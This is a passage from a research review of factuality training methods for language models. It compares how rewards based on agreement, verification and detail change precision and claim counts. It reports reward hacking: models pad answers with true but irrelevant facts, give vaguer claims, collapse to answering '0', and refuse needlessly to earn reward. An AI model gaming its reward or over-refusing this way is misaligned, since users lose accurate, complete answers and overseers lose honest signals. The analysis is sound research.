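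As written, the formula also has loopholes that would reward an answer for stating a fact twice in similar words or for splitting one common sentence into two.

### FactTune's average

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had already trained models on their own confidence, averaged across the claims in an answer. In their method, FactTune, GPT-3.5 extracts the atomic claims from an answer and turns each into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 7B answers the question 20 times, a program groups equivalent answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. Training with DPO then favours answers whose claims have a higher average score.

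The score does not depend on whether the claim matches the largest group. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and all 20 answers say he plays the cello, the false claim scores 1.0. So the reward favours subjects the model knows about, whether or not the biography gets them right. It probably favours broad claims too, since a claim about someone's year of birth leads to an easier question than a claim about the exact date.

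The table compares each model before and after training on this score. Llama 1 and Llama 2 had already been fine-tuned on sample answers.

| Model and task | True claims | False claims | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 → 10.6 | 12.2 → 2.9 | 56.8 → 78.3 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | 70.1 → 84.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, biographies | 19.0 → 20.9 | 6.4 → 4.8 | 74.8 → 81.2 |
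| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 → 12.3 | 6.3 → 6.9 | 63.0 → 64.2 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 → 11.4 | 6.8 → 4.8 | 63.5 → 70.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat, medical questions | 9.6 → 10.3 | 5.5 → 5.7 | 63.6 → 64.5 |

The clearest loss is in Llama 1's biographies, which shrank from 26 claims to 13.5. About nine of the lost claims were false and three were true. But the number of true claims rose in half of the rows. It also rose in both fine-tuned models' biographies when Tian and colleagues averaged the results of checking claims against Wikipedia instead of averaging the model's confidence in them.

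Averaging the scores of an answer's claims therefore gives the model an incentive to say less, but the incentive can be weak. DPO trains the model on differences between answers it already writes, here ten short biographies of each person. If none of the ten is a single very safe sentence, no training pair directly favours such an answer.

### More claims from Llama, fewer from Phi

Training with ACPO raised precision for both Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 Mini on LongFact and on a set of biographies. Llama 3 8B made more claims after training, while Phi-3 Mini, which has about half as many parameters, made fewer. The last two columns below are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average claim count by the average precision.

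| Model and test | Precision (%) | Claims per answer | True claims (estimate) | False claims (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, LongFact | 79.8 → 82.1 | 121.2 → 143.8 | 97 → 118 | 24 → 26 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 55.9 → 58.0 | 61.0 → 68.0 | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
| Phi-3, LongFact | 78.0 → 84.6 | 90.2 → 70.7 | 70 → 60 | 20 → 11 |
| Phi-3, biographies | 41.7 → 51.8 | 88.4 → 67.1 | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 |

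Llama's answers became longer and slightly more precise. Phi-3's LongFact answers lost about 15% of their true claims and 45% of their false ones. The trade-off was much better for biographies, which lost about 6% of their true claims and 37% of their false ones.

Chen and colleagues emphasize that ACPO had higher precision than FactAlign, a method that checks claims against Wikipedia, by an average of 1.95 points over the four comparisons. Most of that advantage comes from Phi-3. But FactAlign raised Phi-3's claim count on LongFact to 113.8 per answer, with a precision of 81.2%, which implies about 92 true claims per answer, compared with 60 for ACPO. The paper reports a LongFact F1 score only for Llama, where ACPO scores 83.8 and FactAlign 80.3.

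The paper's explanation for the difference between the models is that Phi-3's samples agree less often. Phi-3 had three single-sentence clusters for every cluster with at least two sentences, compared with 1.8 for Llama. A longer answer from Phi-3 therefore risks more penalties, so its preferred answers tended to be shorter than the rejected ones (307 against 327 in the paper's measure of length). Llama's preferred answers tended to be longer (478 against 457).

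This is broadly what the formula for the sum predicts, but the cluster ratio exaggerates how often Phi-3's sentences lose a point. An isolated cluster contains one sentence, while a shared cluster can contain dozens. The 30 answers to a question formed 245 clusters for Phi-3, with each answer contributing to 14, and 290 for Llama, with each contributing to 23. Assuming that an answer contributes one sentence to each cluster, the averages are roughly:

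| Model | Shared sentences per answer | Isolated sentences per answer | Share of sentences that score +1 | Score per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 73% | +10.6 |
| Phi-3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 56% | +1.8 |

(The paper's table of cluster counts labels the smaller model Phi-3.5 Mini, which may be a slip.)

Both models wrote about six isolated sentences per answer, and they differ in how much they repeat. Phi-3's average sentence had a 56% chance of gaining a point rather than losing one, so length by itself should have mattered little. But the sentences that make one answer longer than another may be more obscure than average, and their chance of gaining a point could easily be below half. Llama's average is high enough that extra sentences would usually raise the score even if they were repeated somewhat less often than average.

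### Changing ACPO's rules

Chen and colleagues then varied the rules and tested Phi-3 on biographies. All the models in this table, including the untrained one, always choose the most probable next token.

| Training rule | Precision (%) | Claims per answer | True claims (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.9 | 85.3 | 37 |
| ACPO | 51.8 | 67.1 | 35 |
| ACPO, clusters need three sentences | 50.4 | 48.7 | 25 |
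| ACPO, no penalty for isolated sentences | 46.9 | 99.7 | 47 |
| Always prefer the longest answer | 41.3 | 97.6 | 40 |
| Always prefer the shortest answer | 42.8 | 10.6 | 5 |
| ACPO, second round of training | 48.2 | 80.5 | 39 |

Requiring three sentences in a cluster instead of two lowers $p$ for every sentence. Under the same assumption of independence, a sentence now needs to appear in about 5.7% of the other answers to be worth including, up from 2.4%. With this stricter requirement, the model dropped another 18 claims, about ten of them true, and precision fell slightly.

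Without the penalty, no sentence can lower the score, so training encourages the model to write as much as possible. Chen and colleagues regard the result as worse alignment because precision was lower than with the full rule. But precision was four points higher than before training, and the estimated number of true claims was the highest in the table. A reader who can check the claims might prefer this version, although about 53 of its claims would be false.

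Preferring the shortest answer cut the number of claims by seven-eighths but left precision unchanged, so brevity can't explain the nine-point gain from ACPO. The agreement score must have helped the model choose better claims.

Balancing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers can also reduce the effect of length on training. In another experiment, the researchers used the five highest-scoring answers to each question as the preferred ones and the five lowest-scoring as the rejected ones, then replaced one or two of the rejected answers with others chosen for length. For Phi-3, one replacement reduced the average length of the rejected answers from 295 to 285, close to the preferred answers' 287. The trained model made 75.6 claims on LongFact, compared with 70.7 under the original rule and 90.2 before training, and precision rose slightly to 85.4%. Balancing therefore recovered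 about a quarter of the lost claims on LongFact, but none for biographies, where the count was 65.4. Similar lengths in the training pairs were evidently not enough to preserve the number of claims, perhaps because the preferred answers had fewer claims per sentence.

In the second round of training, the model's average agreement score on biographies rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but precision fell by 3.6 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on the LongFact questions. Summing the scores within each answer may also have contributed. Before any training, Phi-3's biographies had an average score of −5.61, so a typical sentence lowered an answer's total. After one round the average was positive, which makes longer answers more likely to win. The claim count fell from 85 to 67 in the first round and rose to 80 in the second, as expected if training favored shorter answers at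 first and longer ones later.

The same experiments include a claim count, which was missing for LUQ-Ensemble. When untrained Phi-3 wrote several biographies and a program kept the one with the highest ACPO score, precision rose from 42.9% to 45.7%, while the average number of claims barely changed (85.3 against 84.5).

None of these experiments measures specificity. The LongFact prompts ask for names and dates, which probably discourages vagueness during training. The paper prints only one pair of training answers, and both are specific. The preferred answer gives exact years and percentages. Some of the rejected answer's details are invented, including a company called Cut Stone.

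### When every sample gives the same answer

ACPO uses a fixed set of samples in each round. But in reinforcement learning, the model's samples change during training, so a reward for agreement can reinforce itself. The simplest such reward uses majority voting. The model answers a question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, argue that training on this reward makes the model's most probable answer to a question approach a probability of 1. That answer wins the vote, the reward makes it more probable, and it wins the next vote by more. If it was wrong at the start, the model becomes certain of an error. (A penalty for moving away from the original model, which is common in such training, would stop the probability short of 1.)

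The pressure on minority answers also grows as agreement increases. Many developers use GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the group and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $v$ of the answers agree with the majority, the values that the algorithm uses are

$$A_{\text{majority}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}} \qquad A_{\text{minority}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

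At 90% agreement, these are 0.33 for a majority answer and −3 for a minority one. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that as agreement nears 100%, the signal for the majority answer approaches zero, while the penalty for a minority answer grows without limit. A minority answer gets this penalty even if it is the only correct one.

Training a model to give its most common answer favors a vague answer only if that answer was already the most common, or if the matching rule also counts more specific answers as matches for it. With exact matching, "1879" and "14 March 1879" are different answers, so samples that give the full date do not count toward the year. If five samples in ten give 14 March 1879, training should make the model give that date every time.

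The outcome can be worse when one model trains on many questions, because it can learn to give the same answer to all of them. Zhang and colleagues mention that answering "0" to every mathematics problem would get full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 training steps on science questions, Qwen2.5 3B answered "0" both to a question about preparing a sugar solution and to one about the maximum speed of a wheel, although its reasoning contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$.

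Ding (2026) finds in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that this kind of collapse appears only when training uses many problems. In his mathematical model, the problems share parameters, so a small push towards one answer can spread from problem to problem. In a small language model, removing the shared direction from the training updates prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In his simulations, models that were confident at the start did not collapse. As a remedy, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes keeping the vote unchanged but updating the model only on its reasoning, not on the tokens of the final answer.

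A model can train on its own majority answers for the length of an ordinary run without collapsing. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this training raised Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 63.6% to 67.8%, about the same as training with GRPO on the correct answers (67.4%). *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution to an update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes therefore do little harm unless their errors push the model in the same direction. On problems outside the training set, wrong majority answers changed to correct ones about three times as often as they would have through resampling alone.

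### Agreement rewards for open-ended text

For longer text, researchers have also tried training models on similarity between samples. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drew 64 translations or summaries for each input, converted them into vectors and kept the largest cluster. It then used DPO to train the model to prefer the text with the highest average similarity to the others in that cluster over the text with the lowest.

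The largest Llama model tested, with 8 billion parameters, barely improved in word overlap with reference summaries, going from 20.68 to 20.72 on news and from 29.48 to 29.69 on medical abstracts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved much more, from 16.44 to 20.69 on news and from 18.81 to 29.63 on abstracts. These scores don't suggest that the summaries lost much content, although word overlap can miss a loss of detail. Translation is also a weak test of vagueness, because the source text determines what the translation should say.

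Rewarding low entropy was less reliable. It raised the same Llama model's word overlap on news summaries to 23.23, but the model's score for translating from German fell from 20.22 to 0.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) rewards a response for being unsurprising to another model, rather than for agreeing with other samples. Core does nearly the reverse, giving more weight to surprising claims, although an exact date such as Einstein's birthday should not be surprising to a model that has learned it. The trained models beat the untrained ones in every direct comparison. The paper acknowledges that the reward could in principle push a model towards the most predictable responses. It reports no such collapse, but it tested only small models and no very long training runs.

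In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on its own estimates of whether its claims were true. Precision on LongFact rose from 68.5% to 71.8%, but recall, measured against a target of 64 supported claims, fell from 0.61 to 0.23. If no answer reached the target, the average fell from about 39 supported claims per answer to about 15. Recall also fell on two other sets of questions, and a judge preferred the trained model's LongFact answers to the original's in 9% of comparisons.

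The other reward, called Intuitor, measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour particular next tokens. When Li and colleagues applied it to a fine-tuned version of the same model, precision on LongFact rose from 76.0% to 77.4% and recall barely changed, from 0.403 to 0.397. So a reward for certainty does not always make answers less informative, though the gain in precision was also small.

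Training can also cause a large loss of detail for reasons other than certainty. FAITH, the method that left biographies with an average of 0.6 claims, bases its rewards on what the model seems to know, estimated from sampling agreement and semantic entropy. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* traces the one-word answers to other parts of the training. The model first learns from short reference answers, and the reward then accepts any answer that the reference contains. "1879" would pass if the reference were "14 March 1879", so a model could become vaguer without any reward for agreement.

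Developers can also combine agreement with a check on the final answer. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) rewards a step in a model's reasoning when the model's other attempts at the problem support it, and penalizes the step when they contradict it. This would favor broad steps, which other attempts are more likely to support and less likely to contradict. But the weight of each attempt depends on the reward for its final answer, so agreement with an attempt that solved the problem can count for more than agreement with one that failed.

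## Rewarding answers only when every claim is correct

Rewarding a model for agreement also rewards errors that it repeats. A developer with reliable documents can avoid this by checking an answer's claims against them. The strictest version of this method rewards an answer only if every claim passes. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Xiaomi trained two models this way. After training, the models made far fewer errors but also far fewer claims.

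### The cost of an extra claim

Suppose each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. Ten claims are then all right with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, and five claims with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%. More generally, if an answer is entirely right with probability $P$, adding a claim that is right with probability $q$ changes the expected reward by

$$-P(1-q)$$

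This is negative unless the claim is certain, so no uncertain claim is worth adding. F1@K, by contrast, rewards adding any claim whose probability exceeds half the current score.

Making a claim less specific can raise the reward as much as deleting it. If the agreement levels in the short biography of Einstein (1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5) were also the probabilities of being right, the whole biography would be right 36% of the time. Deleting the date of birth doubles that to 72%, and so does replacing it with a year the model is sure of. The reward is therefore the same whether the biography includes the year or omits his birth entirely.

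Assuming that errors are independent exaggerates the pressure. Before training, Qwen3-4B's answers to LongFact questions averaged 22.6 claims, of which 89.9% were correct. If errors were independent, about 9% of answers of that length would be entirely correct, but 38% were. Models tend to know a topic well or badly, so an extra claim on a familiar topic lowers the chance of an entirely correct answer by less than it would if errors were independent.

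Mistakes by the checker add to the pressure. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, an answer with ten claims, all true, has only about a 60% chance of being rewarded. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two annotators audited VeriScore. On the claims where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

### Design of the study

The reward for a long answer is

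$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

where $f_{\text{claim}}$ is 1 if a judge finds support for every claim and 0 otherwise. The judge is GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The format penalty $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty $p_{\text{density}}$ is 1 for an answer that is sufficient but has no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some extra detail, and 0 for a rich one.

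A terse answer therefore loses at most 0.2, which is sometimes enough to make a longer answer score higher. Suppose the judge considers five claims terse and ten claims rich. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, the expected rewards are 0.57 for five claims and 0.60 for ten, so the longer answer scores higher. At 90%, they are 0.39 and 0.35, and the shorter answer scores higher.

For some training questions, the model had to answer from a long web document. For others, it answered from memory, while the judge could see search results the model could not. The judge was instructed to reject anything without a clear supporting excerpt and not to use its own knowledge. The model could therefore lose the whole reward by including a true detail that was missing from those documents, and a broader version of the claim would be more likely to pass.

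Wang and colleagues also trained the models on short questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. They left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, so the density penalty was the only part of the reward that held the answers near their original length.

### Fewer errors, fewer claims

The table compares each model before and after training with a reward based on its final answer and not its reasoning. FACTS Grounding consists of questions about a supplied document. The last column is the share of correct claims multiplied by the number of claims.

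| Model and test | Entirely correct answers (%) | Correct claims (%) | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 5.0 → 44.0 | 28.7 → 52.2 | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 1.0 → 21.2 | 19.1 → 32.7 | 19.7 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0 → 74.7 | 89.9 → 96.2 | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32.0 → 43.0 | 84.7 → 90.5 | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.4 |
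| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 47.1 → 82.4 | 83.6 → 92.6 | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 35.0 → 82.3 | 85.2 → 95.4 | 14.2 → 6.2 | 12.1 → 5.9 |

The number of correct claims fell in every row, but the ratio of correct to false claims lost varied a lot. Qwen's biographies lost about two correct claims and more than nine false ones. On LongFact, where most of Qwen's claims were already correct, it lost about five correct claims for every false one.

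A second version of the training had the model summarize its reasoning and gave the summary to the judge. Qwen's biographies then contained 8.0 claims, of which 75.7% were correct. That is about 6.1 correct claims, more than before training, so an all-or-nothing reward doesn't always reduce the amount of correct information, though it still did in the other five combinations of model and test.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing $f_{\text{claim}}$ with the share of supported claims. Accuracy per claim was slightly higher, and the share of entirely correct answers changed little. The loss of detail may therefore come from rewarding precision in general rather than from the all-or-nothing rule. None of the measurements shows whether the remaining claims were also broader.

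### Refusals that count as correct

The evaluation counts an answer with no claims as entirely correct. Training does something similar, because the judge's instructions pass any sentence that needs no evidence, such as an opinion or a disclaimer. "I don't know" could therefore earn a reward of 0.8 even after the full density penalty, which is more than the expected reward for ten claims that are each 95% likely to be right.

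Human reviewers found that the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the FActScore questions and the MiMo models about 20%. If every refusal counted as correct, refusals account for about 30 of the 44 percentage points in the first row of the table, and only about one in five of the biographies Qwen wrote was entirely correct. Refusals also lower the average number of claims, but even if they contained none, the remaining biographies would average only 7.4 claims, less than half the original number.

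For MiMo, refusals could account for nearly all of the 21.2%. But the version trained with summaries scored only 10.0%, so either it refused less often or some of its refusals included a claim that failed the check.

Refusing seems to be easier to learn than answering correctly. On trivia questions, MiMo's error rate dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy rose substantially only after the error rate had levelled off. Refusing also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When Wang and colleagues removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions.

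KnowRL, a method for short questions, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so a model should answer only if its answer has more than a two-thirds chance of being correct. In the reruns reported in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, training collapsed into refusals whenever the researchers used the published learning rate or skipped the preparatory fine-tuning.

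### Attempts to restore the detail

Wang and colleagues describe the short answers as reward hacking, and they tested two alternatives to the density penalty. In one, a judge compared each answer with the original model's answer to the same question and chose the one with the higher information density. The judge was told to ignore accuracy, and the trained model earned an extra point if the judge chose its answer.

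This barely changed the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept preferring the trained model's shorter answers because the original model's longer ones contained so many errors. If so, the judge was still taking accuracy into account, and the model could get the bonus without adding claims. A bonus that nearly every answer receives also has little effect in GRPO, because GRPO compares answers to the same question.

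The other alternative rewarded the ratio of claims in the answer to claims in the original answer, capped at 1. It made answers longer late in training, but gave the lowest accuracy of the three countermeasures on FACTS Grounding, LongFact and FActScore.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the ratio has a weight of 0.2, like the density penalty, and the original answer has 16.6 claims. Each extra claim adds 0.012 to the reward, whether or not it is true, but lowers the expected reward for correctness by $P(1-q)$, where $P$ is the chance that the original answer is entirely right and $q$ is the chance that the new claim is true. If $P$ is 60%, adding a claim raises the total expected reward only if $q$ is at least 98%. If $P$ is 5%, a $q$ of 76% is enough, and if $P$ is 1%, even a false claim raises it, so the model gains by padding answers that are almost sure to fail.

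### Testing the reward without a density penalty

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *From Refuse to Richness* with a reward that depended only on whether every factual sentence had support. In early runs with a version of Llama 8B, answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

With the safeguard, the share of entirely correct answers rose from 21% to 51% for the Llama model and from 21% to 41% for Qwen3-4B. The average number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6 for Llama and from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen. In a creative writing test, Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 21% to 11%, although such prompts have little to do with factual accuracy.

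The follow-up also measures content directly, using a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover. Coverage fell from 36% to 16% for Llama and from 46% to 33% for Qwen. The Qwen figure is probably misleading, because most of the drop comes from one of the four tests, biographies written without a source text, where coverage fell from 39% to 4%. Coverage on that test fell to about 5% even when the reward was for coverage alone, which suggests a problem with the figure for the untrained model. Over the other three tests, Qwen's coverage fell only from 48% to 43%.

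Adding the checklist to the reward worked better than the earlier countermeasures. The new reward gave a weight of 0.5 to full support, 0.4 to coverage and 0.1 to winning a comparison with the original model's answer. An answer with one error could still receive up to half the reward, so covering more points raised the reward even when the model was unlikely to get everything right. The share of Llama's answers that were entirely correct rose from 21% to 38%, and its coverage rose from 36% to 46%. Its answers had slightly fewer factual sentences than before training (17.8 against 19.4).

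### Verified truth and measured certainty

These experiments reward answers that documents support, so they are evidence that a reward for verified truth can shorten answers. They don't test a reward for certainty, measured as agreement between samples, and neither study reports how that agreement changed.

If an answer earned a reward only when most of the other samples repeated each of its claims, adding an uncertain claim could still only lower the expected reward. Errors that the model repeats, such as Gemma's wrong year of birth for Harold Urey, would meet the condition for this certainty reward but not for a verified reward. A correct detail that appears in only one sample could pass the document check but fail the agreement check.

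The two rewards may still teach similar habits in practice. A model that answers from memory doesn't have access to the judge's documents, so it needs some internal sense of which claims are likely to be correct. It may learn to drop the claims that its samples disagree about. Comparing how often its samples agree on dropped and surviving claims would test this. Wang and colleagues used sampling only to choose trivia questions for training, taking those that MiMo had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. The model's knowledge is patchy on those questions, so the incentive to say less should be strong.

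### Penalizing only contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a more lenient all-or-nothing reward, called binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer earns 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. A detail that the pages don't mention doesn't lower the reward, whether it is true or false. The judge is also told not to count missing information as an error, so broad claims keep their advantage here too.

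Training shortened Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after). Answers on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, also became shorter, while their win rate stayed at about 59%. The win rate held steady partly because Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on a test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

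The model also learned to decline short questions that it would probably have got wrong. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that vary in fame, it declined 55% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When it had to guess, its accuracy was the same as before training (about 20%), so it had not lost the knowledge.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues kept the penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

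$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training raises the probability of every answer with a reward of 1 by the same factor. The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses this idea to show theoretically that training makes answers with errors less likely without changing the relative probabilities of error-free answers.

This shortens the average answer, because short answers are more often free of errors. Suppose the original model makes five claims in half of its answers and ten in the other half, and training removes every answer that contains an error. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, the share of short answers rises from 50% to 56%. It rises to 75% if that chance is 80%, and to 97% if it is 50%. Answers should therefore shrink most on subjects the model knows least about.

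With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. (The model was presumably Qwen3-4B, since the main run of Qwen3-8B used 0.001.) The Peking University and Xiaomi study used no such penalty, which may be one reason its models lost more correct claims, although the two studies also differ in their data and judges.

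The gains may not carry over to other set-ups. *Only Say What You Know* reports a rerun of the binary reward with different training questions, in which Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. In the original experiment, it had risen from 23.8% to 54.2%. Over five tests, average recall fell by about two points for Qwen3-4B and three for Qwen3-8B. Recall rose by 12 and 13 points for two Llama models, but a graded reward raised it nearly as much, so the increase may come from the preparatory fine-tuning that the Llama models needed.

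## Rewarding detail and relevance as well as precision

A model rewarded only for precision gains little by adding detail, so several research groups have paired precision with a second goal. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B with DPO on two sets of preference pairs, separately and together. The preferred answer followed the user's instruction better in the first set and had a larger share of correct claims in the second. The researchers then counted the claims in each model's biographies. The win rates below come from a general test of instruction following, against the model trained only on the first set.

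| Preference pairs | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1 |
| Instruction following | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8 |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7 |

Training for instruction following added more than two wrong claims for every correct one, and training for precision removed some correct claims along with wrong ones. Training for both kept most of the added correct claims in the biographies and left about five fewer wrong ones. The full FLAME method also starts from a model trained partly on its own answers instead of human ones. It did better, with 25.9 correct claims and 28.5 wrong ones.

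A judge of instruction following may rate an answer highly because it is detailed or because it sticks to the question, and these experiments can't separate the two. A later reward has separate terms for detail and relevance.

### A reward with three terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. If VeriScore extracts $T$ claims from the answer and finds support for $S$ of them, the reward is

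$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, w$$

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second grows with the number of supported claims. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a judge comparing general quality and relevance prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

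Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that this also favours longer answers. The added 1 has the same effect as counting one extra false claim in every answer, so a single correct claim scores only 0.5, while ten correct claims score 0.91.

Suppose the model considers adding a claim that has a probability $q$ of turning out to be supported. The expected first term changes from $S/(T+1)$ to $(S+q)/(T+2)$, which is an increase only if

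$$q > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

Adding a claim therefore helps only if its probability of being supported is higher than the term's current value. This threshold is 0.67 for Answer A, the biography with 14 supported claims out of 20, and 0.83 for Answer B, which has five broad claims, all supported. The thresholds under F1@20 are much lower, at 0.35 for A and 0.20 for B. Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding an uncertain claim never helps.

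The detail term lowers the threshold. If $p$ stands for $S/(T+1)$ and the logarithm is natural, the new threshold for a long answer is roughly

$$q > \frac{p^2}{p+\lambda}$$

For Answer A, this is 0.66 when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and 0.58 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Doubling the number of supported claims at the same precision adds about 0.007 to the reward when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and about 0.07, equivalent to seven points of precision, when $\lambda$ is 0.1. False claims add nothing to this term, whereas the claim-count reward that Wang and colleagues tried increased with true and false claims alike.

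VeriScore takes about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for a reward computed thousands of times during training. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 prompts, using the most precise of ten answers to each, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more.

### Switching the terms on and off

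The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o was the judge for the win rates against the untrained model, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was the judge during training.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
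| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The precision term alone raised precision by 24.7 points. The answers also gained six or seven supported claims, even though the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, so a reward for precision evidently need not reduce the amount of correct information. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped. The starting point may have helped too, because the preparatory fine-tuning had cut the average to 17.5 supported claims at a precision of 55.9%, so a claim needed only a slightly better than even chance of being supported to be worth adding.

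However, these answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's, even though they were more precise and had more supported claims. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. When Chen and colleagues looked at the answers, they found more general statements that were true but had less to do with the question. (The gain in detail is surprisingly large for such a small $\lambda$, so some of it may be chance variation between training runs.)

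In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Padding like this raises precision without correcting anything. If an answer about Wildes has eight claims and the evidence supports two, the first term is 0.22. Adding 20 true statements about immigration law raises it to 0.76.

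Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. Chen and colleagues use this version as their main model, so their headline result comes from a reward with no detail term. This model's answers still had 23% more supported claims than the untrained model's.

When the reward combines precision, detail and relevance, the weight on detail controls a trade-off. At a weight of 0.01, the model made about four more supported claims and two more unsupported ones than the main model. At 0.1, it made 88% more supported claims than the untrained model, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. Precision was almost the same at both weights, so measuring precision alone would not have revealed the drop in win rate.

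Controlling length in the training data did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. Precision reached 67.8% with 25.7 supported claims, about as good as reinforcement learning on precision, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

No human checked these answers, and VeriScore produced both the reward and the final score, although with different underlying models. The size of the gain also depends on the setup. When *Only Say What You Know* applied this type of reward to five models, using different training questions, precision changed by at most 2.2 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, precision went from 62.9% to 63.0% and recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, though the preparatory fine-tuning may again explain part of the increase in recall.

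### Five training methods on one base model

Papers on factuality training usually use their own base model, questions and metric, so their results are hard to compare. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduces five methods, first in their original set-ups and then on a common base model, Llama 3.1 8B. It calls Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO.

| Method | Training algorithm | What the training favours |
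|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO | Answers with higher precision, and answers that follow instructions better |
| FactAlign | KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad | Answers with an F1@100 above the model's own average |
| KnowRL | GRPO | Correct short answers, then refusals, then errors |
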